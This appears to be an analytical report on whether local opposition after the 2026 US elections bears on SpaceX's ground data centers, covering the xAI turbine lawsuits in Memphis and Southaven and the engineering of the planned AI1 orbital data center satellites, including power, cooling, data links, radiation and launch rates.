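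Amy Acton, a Democrat and former director of Ohio's health department, defeated the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy in the race for governor of Ohio. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Ohio with Texas and Georgia as states whose new governors have promised to reexamine data center expansion. That promise commits them to much less than a moratorium would. Ohio voters might accept stronger action, since 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University that Trapnell cites.

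Two Senate races drew attention for similar reasons. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate after making data centers a central theme of his campaign and calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." In Texas, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whom Musk had spent heavily to support. Senators have no say over zoning or state permits, so these wins matter mainly for federal law.

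ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a Data Center Watch analysis of the 34 governor's races that had been called by then. The analysis found that 32 of the winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums. "Stronger regulation" is a broad category, though, and would presumably include a governor who only wants data centers to pay for their own power lines.

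### What a Texas governor can do alone

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the legislature begins its regular session. She cannot simply stop Texas from approving data centers, because the state has no single permit that she could withhold. A developer usually needs an air permit from the state's environmental commission for its generators, and a grid connection under rules that the Public Utility Commission oversees. Cities can control land use through zoning, but Texas counties mostly cannot, and many of the largest sites are outside cities.

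The governor appoints the members of both commissions and chooses their chairs. But the members serve staggered six-year terms, the state Senate must confirm them, and a new governor cannot remove her predecessor's appointees. Most of the commissioners deciding on permits in early 2027 will therefore be Abbott's appointees. Hinojosa could ask them to slow down and could appoint skeptics as terms expire, but that would take years to have the effect of a moratorium.

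Hinojosa's quickest option would be an emergency order. Texas law lets a governor declare a disaster for 30 days at a time, renew the declaration and issue orders with the force of law. Abbott used these powers to close bars during the pandemic. Hinojosa might argue that data centers threaten the grid or the water supply, but a court would ask why data centers that haven't been built are an emergency. The law is also clearer about a governor's power to waive state rules than about any power to stop agencies from granting permits under them. An emergency order might stay in force for a few months while the lawsuits proceeded, which could be long enough to get developers to negotiate.

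Republican State Representative Brian Harrison has called for a special session to limit the governor's emergency powers before Hinojosa takes office, according to CadNews' *Hinojosa vows to protect Texas citizens from data centers*. Only Abbott can call a session before then.

A lasting moratorium, new conditions on labor, new powers for counties and an end to tax breaks would all require legislation. Democrats won the Texas House, but the Senate is not on Ballotpedia's list of chambers that changed hands, so Republicans still control it and Hinojosa will need some of their votes. Her power to veto bills the industry wants and to call special sessions on subjects she chooses gives her leverage. If the regular session ends in the spring without a law, she will have to call a special session or wait for the next regular session in 2029.

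After the election, Hinojosa repeated her promise to pause new data center approvals until the legislature acted, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). She had done so by November 7. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that its members would keep building, and President Trump said he would work with states that want the projects. The most likely result is that Texas will set conditions on new data centers and projects already under construction will go ahead.

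### How far data centers decided the elections

The exit poll figure that reporters cite most often is 56%. Whalen, who credits it to NBC News, writes that this share of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Other accounts credit the same number to CNBC. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took it to mean that data centers were a top issue for a majority of voters.

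That reading is too strong. A voter can have many major factors, and people asked about one subject at a time tend to agree that it matters. The question also combined data centers with AI in general, so it counted people worried about their jobs or their children's schoolwork. The 56% also doesn't show which way those voters leaned. The Associated Press judged that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reported that voters in NBC's polling cared most about economics and preferred Democrats on that and almost every other subject.

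Democrats also did well nearly everywhere. Two days after the vote, they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, the second-largest gain by either party since 2016, and Republicans had not added members in any chamber. With a national wave of that size, many of the same candidates would have won even if data centers had not been an issue.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers evidence that looks more specific. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it considered favorable to the industry. But congressional Republicans tend to favor data centers, averaging 3.64 on a scale where 5 is most favorable, while Democrats average 1.97. In a bad year for Republicans, most of the losers would be friendly to data centers regardless of voters' views on the issue. It would be useful to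 compare the Republicans who lost with those who kept their seats in similar districts.

Campaigns evidently believed data centers would sway voters. They spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator whom her ads called "Data Center Darline." Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the race for Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory, because ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water. Winners are not very reliable judges of why they won, but water matters more in a race for agriculture commissioner than in most others.

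An exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject, so its poll deserves some caution. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the issue won Democrats votes, especially since they led on almost every other issue.

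Data centers probably helped Democrats slightly, mostly by giving them a local example of rising costs. That could have decided a close race, but the available polling doesn't show which one. The best evidence that the issue can remove politicians from office is a recall in Piqua, Ohio, which a national wave doesn't explain because it was over a single project. Voters there recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center a year earlier. In the same election, they banned data centers by two to one.

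Some Republicans also oppose data centers. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor attacked the Democrat, David Crowley, for being too soft on them. Crowley, who had opposed a moratorium, came to support one, promised to abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and won. In Hubbard, Ohio, more than three-quarters of voters backed a ban a few weeks after Trump had held a rally nearby and praised the rapid construction of AI infrastructure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found from its exit polls that large majorities of voters opposed a data center in their own community. A Republican win in the next election therefore wouldn't necessarily bring developers relief.

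### The capacity at stake

Tiarsmith reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to tighten their rules hold 45% of planned US data center capacity, with Texas alone near 25%. These figures cover everything developers plan to build in those states, so they don't measure how much construction the elections will prevent. A rule that makes data centers pay for new power lines would count as tighter but might stop almost no construction, and many of the planned projects would have failed anyway.

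Texas makes up more than half of the 45%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether Hinojosa can impose the pause. If the Texas Senate blocks her and the courts reject an emergency order, the exposed share falls to about 20%. Even if she succeeds, the pause would mainly affect projects that lack approvals, and sites already under construction, such as OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, would probably continue.

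Analysts think the Democratic wins for governor are likely to slow data center development, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. OpenAI responded on November 5 by publishing a list of commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told the Associated Press that he expects the new officials to try to keep their promises, but that communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies as a result.

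### The fall in share prices

Some investors seemed alarmed. At 11:25 a.m. on November 5, Tiarsmith reported that shares in Nebius were down 13.94%, CoreWeave 9.85% and SpaceX 7.4%. Nebius and CoreWeave rent out AI computing from data centers on the ground.

These falls are weak evidence about the vote. The prices are from the middle of the second trading day after the election, so investors had already had a full session to react to most of the results. Tiarsmith notes that one of the three companies has no clear link to the vote. Amazon and Microsoft, which build data centers on an enormous scale, rallied. Investors may have expected restrictions to hurt smaller companies more, but they could equally have been trading for unrelated reasons.

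The whole market may have been falling as well. A ticker on Tiarsmith's page shows the S&P 500 down 3.6% and the Nasdaq 100 down 5.5%, which would make SpaceX's loss fairly ordinary. But the ticker may be from a different session, because it has no date and such a large fall in the Nasdaq 100 would be surprising on a day when Amazon and Microsoft rose.

SpaceX's shares fell after the vote, when they should have risen if investors had seen orbit as a way to avoid local opposition. The fall is only slight evidence against the idea that the elections improved the prospects of data centers in space, because SpaceX also depends on its data centers on the ground, and satellites that have yet to launch could hardly make up for trouble there within two days.

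### The prospects of a federal moratorium

A national moratorium would strengthen the case for putting data centers in orbit more than any local vote, because developers could no longer avoid a ban by moving to another state, though they could still build abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national pause in December 2025, and the new Congress will be much more sympathetic than the old one. Data Center Watch found that the vast majority of winning candidates for Congress and governorships had expressed support for stronger regulation or even a moratorium, according to the Associated Press.

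Even so, a federal moratorium is very unlikely before 2029. A bill would need a majority in the House and, under the Senate's current rules, 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, perhaps the industry's biggest champion, could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Democrats fell far short of that, so they would need dozens of Republicans to vote against their own president. Many Republican voters dislike data centers, but supporting tighter rules at home is much easier than supporting a national ban.

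Congress is more likely to pass a modest measure, such as a requirement to disclose water and energy use, perhaps as part of a spending bill that Trump would not want to veto.

A broad moratorium could still happen at the state level. Conserve Ohio hopes to put its 25-megawatt limit to a statewide vote in 2027, but *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reported that record turnout in November had made this harder. The number of signatures needed for a constitutional amendment depends on how many people voted in the last election for governor. The group has also asked the outgoing legislature to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year.

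## SpaceX's data centers on the ground and their neighbors

Nearly all of SpaceX's AI computing is on the ground, and its largest data centers are in Memphis, Tennessee. The company runs them partly on gas turbines that it installed without air permits, and it faces two federal lawsuits from people who live nearby. As of late November 2026, no court had ordered SpaceX to stop running the turbines. The company plans to build several times as much capacity on the ground in 2027 as it has today.

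### The Colossus sites

xAI opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in 2024 in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. The company said the work took 122 days. In March 2025 it bought the site for a much larger one, Colossus 2, in South Memphis, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), and in January 2026 Musk called it the first on the scale of a gigawatt. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, an investor's blog post, put the company's total capacity at 1.4 GW in mid-October.

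Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) estimate in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that MiniHard, a new building at Colossus 2, took about five months to build, compared with the usual 12 to 18. They expect another building, just across the Mississippi state line, to take about four months.

SpaceX can build this fast partly because it doesn't wait for a grid connection. It generates much of its own power with gas turbines, many of them mounted on trailers. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the turbines let xAI bypass "the grid (and permitting!)". The turbines for Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, so Mississippi's regulators decide on their permits, although some of the people who breathe the exhaust live in Tennessee.

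### The turbines in Memphis

The dispute began at Colossus 1. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, as saying that xAI installed and ran at least 35 turbines there without the permits it needed. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, campaigned against the turbines.

In July 2025 the local health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The NAACP and a local environmental group appealed, and in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6 to 1, according to a timeline in an anonymous wiki, *Primary documents*. The board called the appeal moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Opponents had arguably helped bring about a permit with some limits on emissions, but they didn't close the data center.

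### The turbines in Southaven

By then xAI was repeating the approach in Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines in Southaven would not need permits. The regulator called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December. Together they can generate at least 495 megawatts, about a third of what 1.4 gigawatts of computing would draw.

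The NAACP argues that no such exemption exists. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant, and it must fit the plant with the best available pollution controls. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) estimates that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, almost seven times the threshold. The complaint also points out that a federal emissions standard counts a turbine as stationary even if it is mounted on a vehicle, as long as it doesn't move while working. Each turbine is 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

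In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized a rule that closed what critics call the "nonroad engine" loophole, under which companies had treated movable turbines like construction equipment. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a web page by Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, shows thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines still running nearly two weeks later.

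xAI did apply for permits for a permanent plant of 41 turbines. At a public hearing in February, not one speaker supported it, but on March 10 the state's permit board approved it unanimously. Hardiman (2026), in *Mississippi regulators approve xAI turbines in Southaven*, notes that the vote followed widespread complaints from residents. The hearing took place about six months after the first temporary turbines arrived, so residents had no comparable chance to object before the pollution began.

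The permanent plant is due in early 2027, according to the local news site Our Tupelo. In the meantime, xAI added more temporary turbines. There were 57 by June, according to court filings reported in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* reports 59.

### The lawsuits

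The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, in federal court in Mississippi on April 14, 2026. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

On June 15 the US Justice Department took xAI's side, asking to join the case and have it dismissed permanently on national security grounds. Judge Debra Brown let the government join in October but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days after the ruling, the department filed a claim asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). It has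 also appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and asked that court to pause the case.

On October 30 Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, and that Congress may let private citizens sue polluters. The ruling removes xAI's main defense but doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. The government's new claim now looks unlikely to succeed before her because, like xAI's request, it rests on the idea that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. The Fifth Circuit could disagree with her on that point.

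The penalties alone are unlikely to change SpaceX's plans. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalties for a year would total at most about $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of what SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in one quarter.

An injunction would matter much more, because it could leave some of the chips at Colossus 2 without power. In late November, Earthjustice's list of developments in the case showed no ruling on that request. If the judge doesn't rule until spring, the permanent plant may already be running with permits, and SpaceX would have less to lose. But Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX is relocating mobile turbines, so the same legal question could arise wherever the turbines go next.

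In the second lawsuit, a proposed class action filed in June 2026, residents sued xAI and SpaceX on behalf of about 10,000 people over "inescapable" noise from the Southaven plant, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI and SpaceX hit with data-centre noise lawsuit*. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, says in the pollution complaint that she wears earplugs to sleep. The companies asked the court to dismiss several of the noise claims, arguing that the claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. SpaceX has since been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

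### What is known about the air

The NAACP's emissions figures are calculations of what the turbines could emit. Such calculations normally assume that turbines run at full capacity all year, so real emissions may be a good deal lower. But the figures cover only the first 27 turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The nitrogen oxides figure is about three times the original estimate, but the number of turbines has only about doubled, so the newer ones may be larger or dirtier.

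There are fewer measurements of the air itself. According to the wiki's timeline of the dispute, four of the area's five ozone monitors have recorded levels above the federal limit. Ozone forms when nitrogen oxides react with other pollutants in sunlight, so the turbines would tend to raise ozone levels, but cars, trucks and Memphis's other industry do too, and the monitors can't separate these sources. Southaven's county still officially counts as meeting federal air standards.

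The news site Parameter reported that University of Tennessee research had found that the early turbines contributed to worse air across Greater Memphis. Parameter didn't describe the researchers' method, which matters because a regional change could have many causes. Measurements at the edge of the site and in the nearest streets would be much better evidence of the turbines' effect. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, so local exposure could be serious even if the plant barely affected the regional average.

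### The case for the power plant

xAI's strongest argument is about fairness. The state regulator told it in advance that it needed no permit, and Brown agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of that position, though she said it did not bind the court. A company that follows its regulator's advice has some reason to expect protection from penalties. That argument is weaker for the turbines xAI added after the EPA's rule in January and the NAACP's warning letter in February.

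Mississippi's government has defended xAI too. It argues that the lawsuit threatens its ability to regulate the state's environment, Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*. Governor Tate Reeves has pointed to new jobs and a $20 billion investment. In Memphis, xAI broke ground in August 2025 on an $80 million wastewater recycling plant, which could address some of the complaints about water that other developers face.

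The company and the federal government also say that stopping the turbines would harm national security. xAI, which makes the AI model Grok, told the Fifth Circuit that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". If so, a sudden shutdown might do real harm. But the military probably needs only a small share of SpaceX's computing, and the company could give that work priority over Grok's other users and the companies that rent its chips. National security also doesn't justify running the turbines without better pollution controls once the company has had time to install them.

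### The plan for 2027

In early November 2026, several outlets reported that Musk expected SpaceX to build about 10 GW of data centers on the ground in 2027. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* traces the statement to an earnings call on October 20, before the elections. Musk had already given a 10 GW target on SpaceX's first earnings call in August.

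The August and October targets seem to differ. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* described the August target as a sevenfold increase, which would raise the total from 1.4 GW to about 10 GW. In October, Musk talked about adding 10 GW in 2027 alone. That would explain why Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing on election day, gave SpaceX's latest estimate as about 13 GW. The other 3 GW is probably the capacity SpaceX expects to have by the end of 2026, roughly double what it had in mid-October.

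SemiAnalysis thinks the plan is possible, and compares it to building all of Google's data center capacity again in a year and a half. It had found sites for more than 9 GW, which leaves almost a third of the target without a known site. It had also found power for more than 8 GW, and 3.6 GW was under construction. SemiAnalysis has a reputation at stake, because it had argued in September that 10 GW was feasible, and it sells the data behind the estimate.

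SpaceX's record suggests that 10 GW in a year is too optimistic. Colossus 2 is adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year, by one account perhaps the fastest construction in the world, and SpaceX would need the equivalent of five such expansions at once. Still, finishing only the 3.6 GW already under construction would more than triple the 1.4 GW. Matching that 3.6 GW in orbit would take about 24,000 to 30,000 AI1 satellites, and SpaceX has not launched any yet.

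The known and likely sites are in three states:

| Site | State | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 | Tennessee | Running |
| Colossus 2, including MiniHard | Tennessee | Running and expanding |
| "Gun Range" plot, near Colossus 2 | Mississippi | Recently bought, with a build time of about four months |
| Colossus 3, near the Southaven power plant | Mississippi | Planned as of the NAACP's complaint in April |
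| Starbase, SpaceX's rocket launch site | Texas | Gas-powered campus due for an approval decision in December |
| Terafab, a planned chip factory in Grimes County | Texas | SemiAnalysis expects it to include a data center |

Most of the growth could come from Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* describes the Starbase proposal as a 10 GW site. The $24 billion price and the 10 GW size probably refer to different stages, because 10 GW would cost $100 billion at the cost per megawatt of the campus proposed in Janesville, Wisconsin.

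### How exposed SpaceX is to local opposition

The neighbors in Memphis and Southaven have cost SpaceX legal fees and perhaps the price of several hundred homes, and they may yet win penalties or an injunction. But there is little sign they have slowed the company down. SpaceX owns its land and makes much of its own power, so residents have fewer approvals to contest before construction starts. In Southaven they mostly had to go to court afterwards, and the state and federal governments both supported the company.

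SpaceX may find it easier still to avoid local opposition at Starbase. Residents voted to make Starbase a city in 2025, and most of them work for SpaceX or are related to someone who does. A vote like the one in Janesville seems unlikely there. Nearby towns and beaches would still get some of the noise and exhaust, but people who live outside the city can't vote in its elections.

The state government could be a bigger obstacle. Compute Forecast's *Democrats' Election Victory Sparks Fresh Fears for Musk's AI Empire* argues that the elections weakened Musk's position because his construction is increasingly centered on Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause approvals for new data centers. Approval of the Starbase campus is planned for December, before she takes office in January. A pause would be more likely to affect any later permits for the campus's gas turbines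 or for a data center in Grimes County.

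## How a data center in orbit works and which local disputes it avoids

A data center in orbit takes no power from the grid, uses no cooling water and has no neighbors, so it avoids most of what residents complain about with data centers on Earth. Launching it causes other disputes, mostly about noise, wildlife and public access around a few launch sites. SpaceX could use its first satellites to answer users' queries, but it would probably still have to train its large models on the ground, as it does in Memphis and Southaven.

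### Power from sunlight

According to *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page for the project, AI1's chips draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Quartz (2026) reported that the solar panels are rated at 150 kilowatts in total and 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of about 600 square meters, a little more than two tennis courts.

Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, so the panels would turn roughly 18% of it into electricity. The best satellite panels convert around 30%, so SpaceX has probably chosen cheaper silicon cells, like those on rooftops. At peak load the chips would use everything the panels produce, leaving nothing for the pumps, lasers and steering, so AI1 will presumably draw on a battery. At average load it would have about 30 kilowatts to spare.

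Musk's figure of 30% more solar power above the atmosphere is about right. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, about 36% more than the roughly 1,000 watts that strong midday sun delivers on the ground.

The larger gain comes from having almost no night. Over a year, a solar farm in a good location on the ground averages about 25% of its peak output, because of darkness, clouds and low sun. A panel in constant sunlight therefore collects more by a factor of

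1,361 / (1,000 × 0.25) ≈ 5.4

The venture investor Tunguz, summarizing SpaceX's prospectus, also gives a factor of five. Google's estimate is higher. In *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Beals (2025) says a panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth. A factor of eight assumes that the solar farm on the ground averages only 17% of its peak output, which is realistic in a cloudy region but not in the deserts where a company would want to build one.

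SpaceX plans to use a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane turns once a year so that it keeps the same angle to the Sun. Sunlight is nearly constant only in the dawn-dusk version of this orbit, which follows the line between day and night. Satellites in some other sun-synchronous orbits spend a third of their time in shadow.

Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, Musk's claim that a satellite has no night is slightly too strong. At AI1's altitude, which Notebookcheck puts at about 600 kilometers, a satellite in this orbit passes through Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes per orbit during about three months of the year. Running the chips through the longest of these eclipses would take about 40 kilowatt-hours, less than most electric cars store. SpaceX could add a battery of that size or slow the chips down during the eclipse. Either way, the yearly gain over the solar farm stays above a factor of five.

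### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. On the ground, moving air or water carries it away. Space is cold, but a vacuum is also an excellent insulator, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. A satellite can only lose heat by radiating it as infrared light, and for that it needs large panels. The heat that a flat panel radiates is

P = 2εσAT⁴

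P is the heat in watts, A is the panel's area in square meters and T is its temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 2 is there because the panel radiates from both faces.

With an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 330 kelvin (57°C), each square meter of panel radiates about 1,210 watts, so the chips' average load of 120 kilowatts needs about 100 square meters. The panel also absorbs heat. SpaceX can avoid most of the direct sunlight by keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun, but infrared radiation from Earth would raise the required area by about 10%.

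That is very close to the real design, which has up to 110 square meters of liquid radiators, according to TechSpot. At the peak load of 150 kilowatts, the same radiator would have to run a little under 20 degrees hotter. So the published figures are physically consistent, though they leave little margin.

The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the radiator would need about 145 square meters at 300 kelvin but only 78 at 350. Chips that tolerate hotter coolant therefore save a lot of weight, but they also tend to fail sooner.

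A pump has to move heat from the chips to the panels by circulating a liquid, probably ammonia, since water could freeze. A grain of dust moving at orbital speed could puncture a pipe, so SpaceX has included spare pumping loops and shielding.

SpaceX advertises this as "superior cooling" and expects it to cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten. That is plausible, since a satellite needs pumps but no chillers or fans. But this way of cooling adds weight. SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, which works out to between 1.7 and 2.1 tons for the whole satellite. A rack of the same type on the ground has weighed about 1.4 tons without solar panels or a radiator, so SpaceX and Nvidia will have to make it much lighter.

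### Chips and data links

Nvidia (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs work together almost like one large chip. On December 1 it presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of the Vera Rubin platform that it redesigned with SpaceX for use in space, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). Nvidia supplies only the computers. Its partners have to provide the spacecraft, solar panels, cooling and communications, so most of what is unproven about AI1 is SpaceX's responsibility.

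A user's query would travel by radio to a Starlink satellite, which would relay it by laser to an AI1 satellite. The chips there would compute an answer, which would return the same way, either directly to a Starlink customer or through a ground station connected to the ordinary internet. Clouds block lasers, so the last step would usually be by radio.

Text needs very little of this capacity. A satellite that wrote a million words a second would send about 50 megabits per second, roughly what a household broadband connection carries. Images and video need far more. The delay is also small compared with the seconds a model often takes to write its answer. Light covers 600 kilometers in two milliseconds, and a few hops between satellites would add tens of milliseconds.

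### Which AI work suits orbit

Answering queries, or inference, suits orbit because each satellite can work alone. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough to hold a very large model. SpaceX would occasionally need to upload a new model to every satellite, but sending one terabyte over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes only 80 seconds.

Training a large model is much harder to split up. Thousands of chips each handle part of the calculation and constantly exchange results, so one slow link can delay them all. Each of the 72 GPUs in a recent Nvidia rack has its own connection of at least 800 gigabits per second to other racks, for a total of nearly 60 terabits per second. Google has tested a laser link at 1.6 terabits per second in a laboratory and expects to need tens of terabits per second, according to Particle News.

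Google hopes to close that gap by flying the satellites in tight clusters. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away collects only a quarter of the light, and the link can carry less data. Google's simulations suggest that small thruster corrections would be enough to hold such a cluster together at an altitude of about 650 kilometers. SpaceX says AI1 will have high-speed laser links between satellites but doesn't give their speed on its project page.

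Some training might move to orbit earlier. In one common method, a model makes millions of attempts at problems and learns from the ones that succeed. Making the attempts is much like answering queries, so satellites could work separately from one another and send back the results.

The limits on training would make AI1 a poor replacement for the data centers that SpaceX's neighbors have sued over. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share offering, describes those data centers, the Colossus 2 sites in Memphis and Southaven, as part of a gigawatt-scale training cluster.

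### Radiation, repairs and aging chips

Radiation slowly wears chips out as the total dose builds up, and single particles can flip a bit of memory, turning a 0 into a 1. Google Research tested one of its Trillium chips in a proton beam, and the chip's memory began to behave irregularly at a dose of about 2 kilorads. Google expects a shielded chip to receive about 0.75 kilorads over five years in orbit. That is a comfortable margin, but it applies to a Google chip at Google's chosen altitude. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives Starmind's altitude range as 500 to 1,002 kilometers, and satellites near the top of that range would receive a higher dose.

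Flipped bits are harder to prevent. The Next Web points out that running three copies of every calculation and taking a majority vote would triple the hardware. That would be excessive for most queries, where a flipped bit might spoil one answer or change nothing noticeable. In a long training run, an undetected error can spread to everything that follows, which is another reason to keep training on the ground.

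Nobody can walk up to a satellite and replace a broken part. Brandon Lucia, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of maintenance by 10 or perhaps 100 (*Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). The likely solution is to let chips fail and launch enough spares to make up for them. Companies already tolerate many failures in large data centers on the ground, but they can eventually replace those parts.

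Chips also become outdated, since a new generation arrives every two or three years. The owner of a building can swap the racks and keep the power connection and cooling system, but the owner of a satellite has to throw away the panels and radiator too. Old chips are worth running for longer in orbit, though, because a satellite's sunlight is free and nobody else can use its panels. On the ground, old chips take up scarce power that newer chips could use better.

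### What has run in orbit

Two satellites have carried modern data center chips into orbit, and neither belongs to SpaceX. They are probably the two that Musk told Baron were working fine.

The startup Starcloud launched the first orbital data center in November 2025. It carried a single Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used on the ground, which ran one of Google's AI models and trained a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that training in orbit is possible in principle, but with only one chip, it did not test fast links between satellites. Starcloud has since raised $250 million to run inference in orbit (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Its main difficulty now is booking launches for after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

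Google's prototype for Project Suncatcher launched on October 1, 2026, on a Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. Google built the refrigerator-sized satellite with the imaging company Planet. It has four TPUs and about 1,000 watts of solar power (Haslam, 2026, *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*). Before launch, engineers shook it along all three axes to imitate the rocket's vibration, because chips can experience forces of 50 to 100 times gravity on the way up (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

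The chips process simple queries for only 15 minutes at a time because they would otherwise overheat. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the flight "a very minimal test" and said the radiators were among the heaviest components on board. Google wants the satellite to work for a year and plans to launch two more in 2027 to test the link between them.

AI1 would have to do far more than either of these. Its chips would use at least 120 times as much power as Suncatcher's panels supply, and they would run almost continuously. According to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025), the Google team concluded in 2025 that the idea faced no fundamental physical or insurmountable economic barriers, but that heat, ground links and reliability remained engineering problems. The flights so far suggest that the chips will survive, but they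 provide much less evidence about whether a 110-square-meter radiator will unfold properly and keep working for years.

### What a gigawatt in orbit would take

A gigawatt would take about 8,300 satellites at 120 kilowatts each. Together they would have about 5 square kilometers of solar panels and weigh between 14,000 and 18,000 tons. Launching them would take 140 to 180 Starship flights if each carried 100 tons, roughly SpaceX's target. The number could be higher, because a rocket can carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit than to an easier one, and the folded satellites may fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit.

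If the satellites last five years, about as long as a Starlink satellite, SpaceX would need to launch nearly 1,700 replacements a year to maintain each gigawatt.

In May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration raised the limit on Starship launches from Starbase, in south Texas, from 5 to 25 a year. Federal environmental reviews of two Florida launch pads considered up to 120 more a year. If Starships launched from all three pads at those rates and carried only data center equipment, they could put about one gigawatt of data center capacity into orbit each year. Musk expects SpaceX to add about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027. Adding that much in orbit in a year would require four or five Starship launches every day. People near the launch sites already object to the current pace.

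### Disputes around SpaceX's launch sites

NPR notes that orbit offers nearly unlimited free energy and "no protesters". The launch sites have plenty.
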